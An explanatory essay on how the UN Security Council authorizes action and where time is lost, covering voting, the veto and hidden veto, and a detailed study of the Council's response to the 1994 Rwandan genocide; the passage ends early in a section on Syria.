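# How fast the UN Security Council acts in a crisis: the record from Rwanda to Ukraine, and what it implies for an AI emergency

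## How the Security Council authorizes action, and where time is lost

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. It has fifteen members, and its decisions can bind all 193 UN member states. When one state invades another, or a government massacres its own citizens, the Council can order an arms embargo, send peacekeepers or permit other states to use force. Member states gave the Council its responsibility for peace and security in Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organization, to ensure "prompt and effective action". The Council's speed in practice matters for any danger that spreads across borders within days or weeks, as an army, an epidemic or a dangerous AI system could.

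### Membership and voting

The Council has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and none may serve two terms in a row. *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the regional split of the elected seats: three for Africa, two for Asia and the Pacific, one for Eastern Europe, two for Latin America and the Caribbean, and two for Western Europe and associated states. The presidency passes to a different member each month.

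Every member has one vote, and every decision needs nine votes in favour. On substantive matters, any permanent member can also veto a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member that does not fully support a draft but does not want to block it may abstain, and the draft then passes if it has nine votes.

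Even without a veto, seven abstentions are enough to defeat a draft, because it needs nine votes to pass. On 30 October 2026, two drafts on the future of the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara failed, one by veto and the other for lack of votes. Russia vetoed an American draft that had 11 votes in favour, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). A rival Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The United States did not need its veto. By the usual convention, which the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) also follows, a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft had enough votes to pass without it. Because neither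 draft was adopted, the 35-year-old mission's mandate expired the next day.

The great powers received a veto in exchange for joining the UN. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had allowed any member of its council to block action, and it had faltered without the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the Yalta agreement of February 1945 limited the blocking power to the permanent members. Governments also accepted that a great power should be able to stop enforcement measures that its own forces might have to join. When smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally told them they were free to defeat the veto, but they would go home having torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy of the draft.

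Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, the part of the Charter under which the Council can impose binding measures, so a permanent member may lawfully veto sanctions or force against itself. States have largely stopped observing even this narrow rule. Security Council Report lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and very few since 1960.

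The veto does not apply to procedural matters, including what goes on the agenda. The four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference said in a joint statement, reprinted in the United Nations repertory of practice on Article 27, that no single member could prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute that a state had brought to it. They argued that later steps might start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so those steps required the permanent members' agreement. Any seven members, permanent or elected, can still keep a matter off the agenda by withholding their votes.

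A permanent member that fails to stop a meeting can still veto the resolution proposed there. On 17 September 2026, Russia objected at the start of a meeting on sanctions against Iran. It argued that the resolution behind the agenda item had expired in October 2025 and that the meeting had no legal basis, Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The meeting went ahead, and Russia and China vetoed the American draft resolution, which had eleven votes.

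### What needs the Council and what does not

The Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, and Chapter VII contains the main exception. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport links or communications with a state. If the Council considers these inadequate, it may take action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42. An authorization is a resolution that permits states or a UN force to do what international law would otherwise forbid.

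Governments can do some of this without the Council. Any of them may stop its own trade with another country, and allies often do so together. But only the Council can oblige every UN member, including the target's friends, to take part, because all members have agreed under Article 25 to carry out its decisions.

States can act without a Security Council vote in three ways. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself against an armed attack, and others may help it, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must immediately report what it does to the Council, but it need not wait for an answer. International lawyers have long disagreed about how far this right extends to an attack that has not yet begun. A government may also act on its own territory, where its police can arrest people, seize equipment and close facilities under national law. Finally,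 it may invite foreign troops or experts in, since force used with a government's consent is not force against that state. Invitations cause problems mainly when two groups both claim to be the government.

These freedoms cover many situations, but they do not extend to using force against a state that has attacked no one and will neither deal with a danger inside its borders nor accept help. The only generally accepted legal basis for force in that case is a Council resolution, so any lawful intervention has to wait for the Council.

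### From alarm to effect

Any UN member may bring a crisis to the Council under Article 35, usually in a letter to that month's president, and the Secretary-General may do so under Article 99. Neither is required to, and there are several reasons a warning may come late or weakened. Neighbours may keep quiet because they fear the state concerned, that state may deny that anything is wrong, and officials may tone down a warning if they expect no government to act on it. Weeks can pass before the Council's own procedure starts.

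The Council can meet within hours of an urgent request because Article 28 requires each member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Members often talk first in closed consultations, which leave no official record. This lets governments test their positions without committing themselves, but it also lets them discuss a crisis at length without a draft text to consider.

A lead state, the "penholder", drafts the resolution. *The journey of a UN Security Council resolution*, published by UN Geneva, describes the usual process. Specialists at the penholder's mission consult other delegations, regional groups and the country concerned. They then circulate a "zero draft", which Nikolai Galkin, a senior official in the UN Secretariat, describes there as "not even a proper draft per se". Comments come back by email, in conversation or over WhatsApp. If no member wants to be the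 penholder, because the crisis is remote or the likely costs are high, the matter goes no further.

Diplomats in New York seldom make the final decision on an important draft resolution. They send it to their capitals, which supply some of the comments. A foreign ministry may have to agree its answer with the defence ministry or the head of government, and an ambassador without instructions can only ask for more time. It is hard to tell from outside whether a delay at this stage comes from indecision or stalling.

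Negotiation then weakens the text. Members can spend days arguing over a single word or phrase; on Gaza, some wanted a "ceasefire" and others a "cessation of hostilities". A penholder who lacks votes or fears a veto can turn a demand into an appeal, drop a deadline or give a force fewer tasks. Each change may win a vote but make the resolution less effective, and may send the draft back to the capitals. Support from outside the Council does not help much. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates opened its Gaza draft to the wider UN membership, and 97 states co-sponsored it within 24 hours. The United States vetoed it on 8 December, according to the veto list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*.

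When the penholder thinks the text is final, UN staff issue it "in blue", meaning printed in blue ink. The Council usually votes within 24 hours, by show of hands. Most of the lost time comes before this formal stage or after the vote.

After the Council adopts a resolution authorizing a force, someone still has to supply the troops. Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements under which states would make troops available, and Article 45 for air contingents held ready for urgent action, but states never concluded those agreements. So for each peacekeeping operation the UN Secretariat has to ask governments for battalions, vehicles and aircraft, and each government decides whether to send any and how soon. The Council can instead authorize a willing state or coalition to act with its own forces, which is quicker if one exists and has troops within reach. Money is a further constraint.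 In March 2026, Security Council Report wrote that a UN financial crisis was cutting the resources for peace operations.

Sanctions need no troops, but governments must write them into national law and enforce them at their own ports and banks. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. The sanctions themselves stayed in force, Lederer (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. They were still binding, but one permanent member disputed their legal basis.

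Besides resolutions, the Council issues press statements and presidential statements. The president gives a press statement to journalists on the members' behalf, and it is not a formal act of the Council. The president issues a presidential statement at a formal meeting, and it enters the official record as the Council's position. Both need the agreement of all fifteen members, so even an elected member can block them, whereas a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Only a resolution can impose sanctions or authorize force. A press statement within hours of an attack may be politically useful, but it does not authorize any action. In a resolution, "decides" normally creates an obligation, while "urges" does not.

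### Measuring delay and deadlock

The Security Council can fail by deciding late relative to the crisis (delay) or by not deciding at all (deadlock). A deadlock occurs when a permanent member vetoes a resolution, when other members expect a veto, or when a resolution lacks the nine votes it needs. Earlier warning or a ready-made draft can shorten a delay, but neither will change the vote of a permanent member that has decided to vote no. A deadlock that breaks after some months will look like a long delay to anyone who reads only the list of adopted resolutions.

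Three intervals help locate the lost time. Agenda time runs from the start of a crisis to the Council's first formal meeting on it. Decision time also runs from the start of the crisis, but ends with the resolution that authorizes the action. Deployment time runs from that resolution to the arrival of the people or measures it authorizes.

Suppose that killings begin on 1 March, a neighbouring state writes to the Council on 10 March, the Council meets on 12 March and authorizes a force on 15 April, and the troops land on 1 June. Measured from the first killings, agenda time is 11 days and decision time is 45 days. Deployment time, measured from the authorization, is 47 days. Measuring from the letter instead reduces agenda time to 2 days and decision time to 36, which makes the Council look faster even though help reaches the victims no sooner.

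A real crisis can have several possible starting dates. A civil war may grow out of months of protest, and an epidemic has a first infection, a first laboratory result and a first official declaration. Deployment time is also ambiguous, because the Council often passes several resolutions on one crisis. The count can start from any of them and end when either the first soldier or the full force arrives. Any such count of days means little unless the start and end dates are given.

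### The veto count and the hidden veto

Council members have cast at least 323 vetoes on 267 proposals since 1946. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), kept by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure, lists 320 vetoes on 265 proposals as of 7 April 2026. That count includes the Chinese and Russian votes against a draft on the Strait of Hormuz, which Onmanorama (2026) also reported. China and Russia have since vetoed the Iran draft of 17 September, which the General Assembly debated on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Russia alone vetoed the Western Sahara draft of 30 October.

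| Permanent member | To 7 April 2026 | Reported since | Total | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (including the Soviet Union) | 156 | 2 | 158 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 0 | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 1 | 23 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 320 | 3 | 323 | 91 |

Other tallies differ slightly. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 162 vetoes by Russia and 95 by the United States as of August 2026, so figures from different compilers should not be added together. The long-run total also includes 60 vetoes, 51 of them Soviet, that blocked applications for UN membership, so it overstates how often the veto stopped action in a crisis.

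Vetoes have become more frequent. Security Council Report counts 36 in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten. France and the United Kingdom last used theirs in December 1989, while China has used its veto more often, and since 2007 it has cast its vetoes together with Russia.

Part of the rise may have occurred without the Council becoming any more blocked, because it now votes on hopeless drafts that it would once have dropped in private. Sievers and Daws (2022), in *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing drafts reveal an increasingly divided Security Council*, find that penholders increasingly call votes they know they will lose, to show the other side's opposition publicly. The number of drafts that failed for lack of nine votes also rose, from five in 1990–2009 to 26 between 2010 and January 2025.

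A permanent member often doesn't need to cast a veto, because the threat of one is enough. This "hidden veto" keeps a draft resolution from coming to a vote or gets it weakened first. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026), which also calls it the "pocket veto", explains why nobody has good figures for it. A written record exists only if a draft circulates as an official Council document, which usually happens only when its sponsors reasonably expect it to succeed. Diplomats sometimes report explicit threats, but implicit ones are harder to establish, and the state in question may deny having made them.

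That explanation is a little at odds with Sievers and Daws, who describe sponsors circulating hopeless drafts because they want them defeated. The two accounts can both be right if sponsors do this only for the minority of hopeless drafts that they think are worth the publicity. Either way, veto totals are a poor guide to who obstructs what. A permanent member whose opposition everyone takes for granted may cast few vetoes because few drafts test it. France and the United Kingdom have cast no vetoes since 1990, but that does not prove that neither has stopped anything. Evidence of whether a threatened veto held the Council back in a given crisis has to come from cables, memoirs and later inquiries.

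## Rwanda 1994: no veto, and six weeks to a larger force

There is an unusual amount of such evidence for Rwanda. Researchers have obtained nearly 300 formerly secret diplomatic cables about the Council's closed sessions, and a UN inquiry has examined the UN's archives. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias organized the killing of about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in some 100 days. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began. No permanent member cast a veto, but the Council first cut the force to 270 and did not authorize a larger one until the 41st day. The larger force had hardly begun to arrive when the genocide ended.

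### The warnings

Rwanda's Hutu-led government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, had been at war since 1990. In August 1993 they signed a peace agreement at Arusha, in Tanzania, which gave the UN the job of supervising it. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the UN's planning visit, estimated that the job would take 4,500 troops. The United States had suggested 100 and France thought 1,000 would do, so UN officials doubted that the Council would accept 4,500 and cut the request to 2,548 before the Council saw it. An independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, later reconstructed these events (United Nations, 1999).

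American officials considered vetoing even the smaller force, according to declassified emails and cables collected in the National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015). In September 1993 Richard Clarke, a senior official on the White House's National Security Council staff, hinted that the United States might use Rwanda to prove it could say no to a new mission. The State Department noted that this might take a veto. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, pointed out that France wanted the mission so that its own battalion could leave Rwanda. After a veto, she said, France would almost certainly pull its troops out of Somalia, where Washington needed them.

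Resolution 872 of 5 October 1993 created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR). The United States voted for it after proposing amendments that weakened the mission. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had wanted the peacekeepers to help recover illegal arms. The Council left that task out of the mandate and told them to contribute to security in Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-free area "established by the parties".

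That wording mattered three months later, on 11 January 1994, when Dallaire, by then UNAMIR's commander, cabled headquarters about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The informant had orders to register every Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium, which supplied UNAMIR's best troops, would withdraw. The informant offered to lead the UN to a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire could not rule out a trap, but he planned to act within 36 hours.

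Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, refused permission the same day in a cable that his deputy Iqbal Riza signed for him. They wrote that a raid would exceed the mandate in resolution 872 and that the mission had to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force". They told Dallaire to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia. Habyarimana denied knowing anything, promised to investigate and never reported back. The party's president reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster. UNAMIR also informed the Belgian, French and American ambassadors, but according to testimony before the US House International Relations Committee, all three refused to protect the informant.

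Nobody informed the Security Council. The United Nations Inquiry did not fault Annan's reading of the mandate, since the Council had deliberately narrowed the mandate, but it held that officials who believed such raids were forbidden should have asked the Council for a better one. The raid itself might have achieved little, because the cache was tiny compared with the 20,000 rifles and 500,000 machetes that the government had imported over the previous two years.

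Dallaire and his political counterpart, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, kept reporting that militias were stockpiling arms. In January and February Belgian officials pleaded for a stronger mandate and a force able to seize weapons, as Reason magazine recounted. The United States and Britain blocked the idea before it came to a vote, citing the cost and the danger to peacekeepers. On 5 April the Council extended UNAMIR by just under four months and made its continued support depend on progress with the peace agreement. New Zealand's ambassador, Colin Keating, reported that the Americans wanted to keep Rwanda on "a short leash". Boutros-Ghali had also threatened Habyarimana's envoy with a UN withdrawal within 15 days. By then headquarters had known for months from Dallaire's informant that the extremists wanted the UN to leave.

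### Fifteen days to a smaller force

On the evening of 6 April, attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it came in to land at Kigali. Within an hour the Presidential Guard had set up roadblocks and the killing of opposition politicians had begun. The next morning soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. They also disarmed, beat and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers assigned to guard her, much as the informant had predicted.

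On 7 April the Council heard an oral briefing and issued a presidential statement condemning the violence, so agenda time, counted from the crash, was one day. On 8 April the Belgian foreign minister, Willy Claes, asked Boutros-Ghali to widen the mandate so that UNAMIR could protect threatened politicians and help foreigners leave. Belgium's ambassador in New York replied to Claes the same day that several permanent members had already told him the Council would not turn UNAMIR into an enforcement mission, and that several Western members were asking whether to keep it at all. Nobody had yet circulated a draft or threatened a veto.

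Governments acted much faster for their own citizens. France sent its evacuation force within hours of the crash, and 600 French soldiers arrived on 8 and 9 April, followed by Belgian paratroopers on the 10th. On 11 April, after French troops had evacuated the foreigners, Belgian peacekeepers left a technical school in Kigali where about 2,000 Rwandans had sheltered with them. Militiamen and soldiers who had been waiting outside for days killed many of the Rwandans.

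On 9 April Clarke wrote to colleagues that UNAMIR was plainly not working and that Washington should seek "a consensus to terminate the UN mission". Three days later Claes told Boutros-Ghali that Belgium was withdrawing and would prefer the whole mission to leave too, and his government began lobbying Council members for a full withdrawal. Albright later told the British ambassador that the Belgians had convinced the United States, but the dates in the National Security Archive collection suggest that it needed little convincing.

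On 13 April Nigeria presented a draft resolution on behalf of the non-aligned members to enlarge UNAMIR and widen its mandate. Its ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, argued that the Council should worry about Rwandan civilians as well as UN staff and foreigners. But the non-aligned states did not provide the resources for a stronger force, according to *Inside the UN Security Council* (Dobbs, 2014), a selection of declassified British, New Zealand and Czech cables. Britain's ambassador, Sir David Hannay, called the protection of civilians "simply not achievable" with what the UN had.

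The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, did not give the Council the option of enlarging the force at this stage. On 14 April Riza presented two options, both assuming a ceasefire: keep the force without the Belgians for a limited time, or reduce it at once to a small political presence with some protection. By the next day Nigeria had settled for keeping what remained of the force.

On 15 April, the American delegation called for UNAMIR's full withdrawal. Its cable home was titled "US Drops Bombshell on Security Council". The delegation had already estimated that it lacked the votes to end the mission, and it was right, because the non-aligned members and others objected. The nine-vote requirement therefore blocked a permanent member's proposal. The United States then indicated that it could accept a deep cut to the force, which Britain and Russia already supported.

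On 20 April, Boutros-Ghali gave the Council three written options: reinforce UNAMIR with several thousand troops and Chapter VII powers, reduce it to 270 people, or withdraw it completely. He had changed his mind at least once, telling aides on 13 April that the force would have to leave and deciding a day later that it should stay. His spokesman now told the press that he preferred reinforcement, but his report to the Council did not recommend it.

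On 21 April, day 15, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 912, which cut the force to 270. The Belgians had already left, and about 1,500 troops and 190 observers remained. Nigeria voted for the resolution after explaining that it preferred reinforcement but saw no political will for that.

### Twenty-six days to reverse the cut

On 29 April Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider its decision to cut UNAMIR. He wrote that some 200,000 people were dead, that UNAMIR had no power to stop the massacres, and that the Council should consider "forceful action". The larger mandate came 41 days after the crash. The Council and the Secretariat took 15 days to reach the cut, another 8 passed before Boutros-Ghali's request, and negotiating the reversal took the remaining 18.

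The Council responded on 30 April with a presidential statement that postponed the substantive decisions. On 3 May Chinmaya Gharekhan, the Secretary-General's representative in the Council, reported "no support from any delegation" for enforcement; members wanted both Rwandan sides to consent first. Two days later Gambari, who had taken over the presidency, warned his colleagues that they risked becoming a laughing stock. He also described a circular problem in which Boutros-Ghali wanted African governments to commit soldiers, but those governments first wanted to know the force's size, cost and logistics.

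Members then asked the Secretariat for contingency plans, adding that they did not expect firm recommendations. On 9 May the Secretariat returned a plan for at least 5,500 troops. The Americans suggested protected zones along the border instead, which Dallaire opposed. On the last day of negotiations, they proposed amendments that would require the parties' consent and postpone most of the deployment. France and New Zealand disliked sending a single battalion first. Members agreed on a text after several hours, and on 17 May the Council adopted resolution 918, which raised the troop ceiling to 5,500 and imposed an arms embargo.

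Boutros-Ghali wrote to African heads of state on 18 May, but few were willing to send soldiers, and those few wanted others to equip and pay for them. The United States was to supply armoured personnel carriers. A former American diplomat recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that senior officials at a meeting in Washington in late May discussed what colour to paint the vehicles. The RPF had captured Kigali airport and would not hand it over to the UN. On 18 June, a month after the vote, UNAMIR had 503 people in Rwanda, and Boutros-Ghali expected the first phase of the deployment in early July at the earliest.

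Meanwhile, France offered to lead its own operation. It had troops ready and wanted Chapter VII authority, which UNAMIR never had. France was an awkward choice because it had kept soldiers in Rwanda from 1990 to 1993 in response to the RPF's invasion. Hannay privately called the plan "crazy" and American diplomats called it "disastrous", according to Dobbs, but Britain and the United States both voted for it. Boutros-Ghali backed the offer on 19 June, France circulated a draft on the 20th, and the Council adopted resolution 929 on the 22nd by ten votes to none. Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstained, and two more abstentions would have defeated it. French and Senegalese troops began Operation Turquoise the same day.

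| Date (1994) | Day | Event | Strength the Council allowed | Strength in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 0 | Killing begins | about 2,500 | about 2,500 |
| 21 April | 15 | Resolution 912 | 270 | about 1,700 (19 April) |
| 17 May | 41 | Resolution 918 | 5,500 | a few hundred |
| 18 June | 73 | A month after the vote | 5,500 | 503 |
| 22 June | 77 | Resolution 929, Operation Turquoise | separate French-led force | about 2,360 by early July |
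| 25 July | 110 | A week after the RPF's victory | 5,500 | 550 |

The decision time for the French operation was 77 days, against 41 for the enlarged UNAMIR, but its deployment time was close to zero. The United Nations Inquiry concluded that UN officials had spent over a month looking for troops, yet thousands became available once a permanent member wanted to send them under its own command. Many of the people it interviewed credited the French operation with saving lives, although others questioned how many. By 18 July the RPF controlled the whole country outside the French zone, and its victory ended the genocide.

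### Why members chose as they did

Most of the governments that resisted a larger force had Somalia in mind. In October 1993, two days before the Council created UNAMIR, American troops had suffered heavy losses in Mogadishu, the Somali capital. When Nigeria argued for reinforcement in April, Britain answered that Somalia had shown how quickly conditions could turn dangerous. Albright told Hannay that if things went wrong in Rwanda, there would be no chance of American support for larger peacekeeping missions elsewhere in Africa. On 3 May President Clinton signed a directive that set strict conditions on such support. Somalia does not fully explain the resistance, however. Clarke was looking for a mission to refuse even before the losses in Mogadishu, and American officials were also worried about budgets and about critics at home who disliked UN command.

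Members also misread what was happening, or found it convenient to. The Council treated the killing as the breakdown of a truce between two armies, and in its press statement of 15 April it called a ceasefire the immediate priority without mentioning the massacres. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, compared the ceasefire talks to "persuading Hitler to reach a ceasefire with the Jews". Because the Secretariat had made UNAMIR's survival depend on a ceasefire, the continued fighting became a reason to leave.

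Poor briefing made this mistake easier to make. Gharekhan briefed members on every subject on the agenda, normally without the departments that worked on Rwanda in the room. Boutros-Ghali was away from New York for much of the critical period. Several ambassadors learned more from outside groups. On 25 April the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières told members that government forces were carrying out a clear policy of genocide, which made a deep impression on Keating.

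Earlier information of that quality would probably have persuaded the elected members to act sooner, but it seems less likely to have persuaded Washington. On 19 April, Eric Schwartz of the White House staff passed on a warning from Human Rights Watch that UNAMIR was protecting perhaps 25,000 people who would become victims of genocide if it left. He asked colleagues whether this was true and whether it should affect the decision, and two days later the United States voted to cut UNAMIR.

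Governments avoided the word "genocide" because of its possible consequences. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the American reluctance partly to fear that the term would compel action under the 1948 Genocide Convention, and on 10 June a State Department spokesperson would say only "acts of genocide". That fear may have been exaggerated, since a White House official drafted talking points on 14 June saying that the Convention obliged no government to take any specific action. In New York, the obstacle was opposition within the Security Council. On 30 April Keating tried to put the word into a presidential statement, but Rwanda's ambassador persuaded other non-aligned members to block it. In June China objected, and the compromise was again "acts of genocide".

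Rwanda had joined the Council as an elected member on 1 January 1994. Its ambassador, Jean-Damascène Bizimana, represented the government whose forces were doing the killing, and he sat in the closed consultations on how to respond. Secretariat officials told the United Nations Inquiry that they held back information because he was there. He also weakened statements in the consultations. He did more damage in these ways than with his vote, which had little effect. The arms embargo passed even though he voted against it.

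The cables quoted from April 1994 contain no threat of a veto, and opponents of a larger force may not have needed one. The governments with the airlift and the money opposed a bigger mission, and the others knew that it could not function without them. States can vote for a force without intending to supply troops, and something close to that happened on 17 May.

### What the Inquiry concluded

The United Nations Inquiry attributed the failure of the whole UN system to a lack of resources and will. It held that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. UNAMIR could not, because it had been weak from the start. It had requested 22 armoured personnel carriers but had only eight, of which five worked. On 8 April most units had enough drinking water for one or two days. Dallaire no longer controlled all of his troops, since the Belgians answered in practice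 to their national evacuation force and the Bangladeshis soon stopped responding to orders.

The Inquiry found the Council's vote of 21 April "difficult to justify" and its delay after 29 April harmful. It blamed Boutros-Ghali for not arguing harder for reinforcement, and the peacekeeping department for considering withdrawal before it had looked into strengthening the mission. It found Belgium's campaign to remove everyone else's troops along with its own "difficult to understand". Belgium, France and the United States had received UNAMIR's warnings and had not acted on them, and most UN members sent nothing.

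The Inquiry spread the blame so widely that its report is less helpful for judging which failure mattered most. It also did not estimate how many people a different decision would have saved. The Council first met specifically to discuss the findings on 14 April 2000, four months after publication (United Nations, 2000).

### Would a quicker vote have saved lives?

Dallaire has maintained that with 5,000 troops and the right mandate he could have saved thousands of people. In the late 1990s the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Georgetown University and the US Army brought together senior officers with peacekeeping experience to test the claim. They accepted his basic premise, according to *A Rwandan Retrospective*, a US military paper on the conference. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998), the Commission's published study, concluded that between about 7 and 21 April such a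 force could have stemmed the violence around Kigali and kept it from spreading to the countryside.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman thinks there was no such window. His argument, published in *Foreign Affairs* at the start of 2000 and then in a book, starts from the pace of the killing. Across most of the country, Tutsi fled within days to churches, schools and stadiums, where they could hold off attackers who had only clubs and machetes. From about 13 April, soldiers and police arrived with grenades and rifles. By 21 April attackers had destroyed most of these refuges, and perhaps 250,000 people had been killed in two weeks. Kuperman estimates that Rwanda had 650,000 Tutsi before the genocide and that 150,000 survived, which means 500,000 were killed. On these figures, about half of the Tutsi victims were already dead on the last day of Feil's window.

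In Kuperman's view, an American president could not have known of a nationwide genocide, and so could not have ordered an intervention to stop it, before about 20 April. The press was reporting a civil war centred on Kigali, and even human rights groups were not yet calling the killing genocide. A force able to stop the killing everywhere would have needed about 13,500 troops and 26,550 tons of equipment. Rwanda is landlocked and had few usable airfields, so he assumes aircraft could have delivered 800 tons a day. At that rate the whole load would have taken 33 days. Troops could have seized the airport within about four days and controlled Kigali within two weeks. They would have reached most of the countryside in the fourth or fifth week, between 15 and 25 May.

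| Intervention Kuperman models | Size | Tutsi lives saved | Share of the death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: the whole country | 13,500 troops | about 125,000 | 25% |
| Moderate: only areas without fighting between the armies | 6,000 troops | about 100,000 | 20% |
| Minimal: air power from neighbouring countries | no ground troops in Rwanda | about 75,000 | 15% |

*The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (Kuperman 2001) concludes that forces ordered in as soon as Western leaders knew of the genocide would have come too late for at least three-quarters of the victims. Kuperman also doubts that 5,000 troops would have been enough. Only about 1,000 of them could have policed Kigali, about three for every thousand residents, and commanders would have had to choose between concentrating the rest and exposing them in small groups.

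Alison Des Forges, who wrote Human Rights Watch's history of the genocide, rejected nearly every step of his argument. Her reply in the same journal, *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (Des Forges 2000), argues that American officials knew enough by 8 April. They knew that extremists had seized power, that these extremists had trained militias and broadcast hatred of the Tutsi for months, and that soldiers were killing Tutsi outside the capital as well as in it. A CIA study in January had predicted half a million deaths if the fighting resumed. Des Forges also thought he exaggerated how early and how fast the killing spread.

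Her main objection is that he modelled the wrong force. More than 2,000 peacekeepers were already in Rwanda, about 1,000 French and Belgian soldiers flew in within days, and 250 US Marines were waiting across the border. Belgian military records describe soldiers stopping attacks once they had permission to shoot. The organizers twice called off attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a Kigali hotel when foreign governments telephoned them in outrage. She argued that prompt action of this kind could have deterred the killers while many Rwandans were still hesitating. Human Rights Watch similarly found that the organizers used two weeks of foreign inaction to intimidate dissenters and win recruits.

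Kuperman answered her in the same issue. Her own book stated that the killers had slain "hundreds of thousands of Tutsi" within two weeks, which is about as fast as he had estimated. The CIA study had offered three scenarios, and only one involved deaths on that scale. Des Forges herself had published an article on 17 April 1994 that did not raise the prospect of genocide. Hutu forces in Kigali outnumbered the evacuation troops five to one, and massacres continued for three months despite repeated international condemnation. William Schulz of Amnesty International USA complained that Kuperman seemed to recognize a duty to stop genocide only where one could stop it completely. Kuperman denied this and pointed out that he had himself estimated that 125,000 lives could have been saved.

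The two sides disagree less about the pace of the killing than their tone suggests. They disagree more about when Washington knew, but the date has little effect on how many people an intervention could have saved. Kuperman estimates that 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, half of whom later died. If Clinton had given the order on 8 April, twelve days earlier than in the original calculation, and everything else in the model had stayed the same, the airlift would still have taken a month. The troops would have reached the countryside in early or mid-May and could have saved at most those 150,000 people, compared with 125,000 in the original calculation.

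The dispute therefore depends mostly on two other questions, whether the relevant force had to fly in from America or was already in Kigali, and whether a show of force in the capital would have stopped the killing in the provinces. The evidence on the second is thin. Events at the technical school in Kigali partly support Des Forges, because people there were safe while armed Belgians stood among them, and the massacre followed within hours of the Belgians' departure. Kuperman accepts that the extremists generally avoided mass killing in front of foreigners. He thinks they did so to avoid provoking an intervention, and would have hurried to finish once one was on its way. Both accounts fit what happened at the guarded sites, and no foreign force tried anything larger in April.

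For the Council, the difference between voting and deploying matters more than either estimate. If it had adopted Nigeria's draft on 13 April and troops had arrived as slowly as they did after 17 May, UNAMIR would have gained almost nobody by mid-May, by which time most of the victims were dead. A quicker vote for 5,500 troops would have helped only if a government had soldiers ready to go, as France did in June. The Council could have done more with the troops already there by ordering them to protect civilians in the first days and pressing their governments not to withdraw them. Dallaire warned against expecting too much even of that, telling a Belgian inquiry that UNAMIR was not equipped, trained or staffed for intervention.

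Kuperman believes that 5,000 well-equipped peacekeepers with authority to seize weapons would have had a good chance of averting the genocide if they had been in place by 6 April, before the killing began. According to Reason, both he and Des Forges found it very hard to excuse the refusal of Belgium's request in early 1994, though they agreed on little else.

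## Syria after 2011: repeated vetoes and one quick agreement

The Council agreed to do very little in Rwanda, so no permanent member had to use its veto, but its members disagreed openly over Syria for more than a decade. Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023, and China joined it in ten of those vetoes. During this period, President Bashar al-Assad's forces shelled, besieged and gassed parts of their own population. Yet in September 2013, 37 days after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, the Council voted unanimously to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and inspectors arrived four days after the vote.

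### From the first protests to the first veto

RTÉ's *Timeline* dates the first protests to 15 March 2011, after a Facebook call for a "Day of Dignity". The unrest centred on Deraa, a southern town where the authorities had detained 15 schoolchildren over anti-government graffiti. About 200 people had died by mid-April, according to IRIN's *Timeline of key events since mid-March* (2011).

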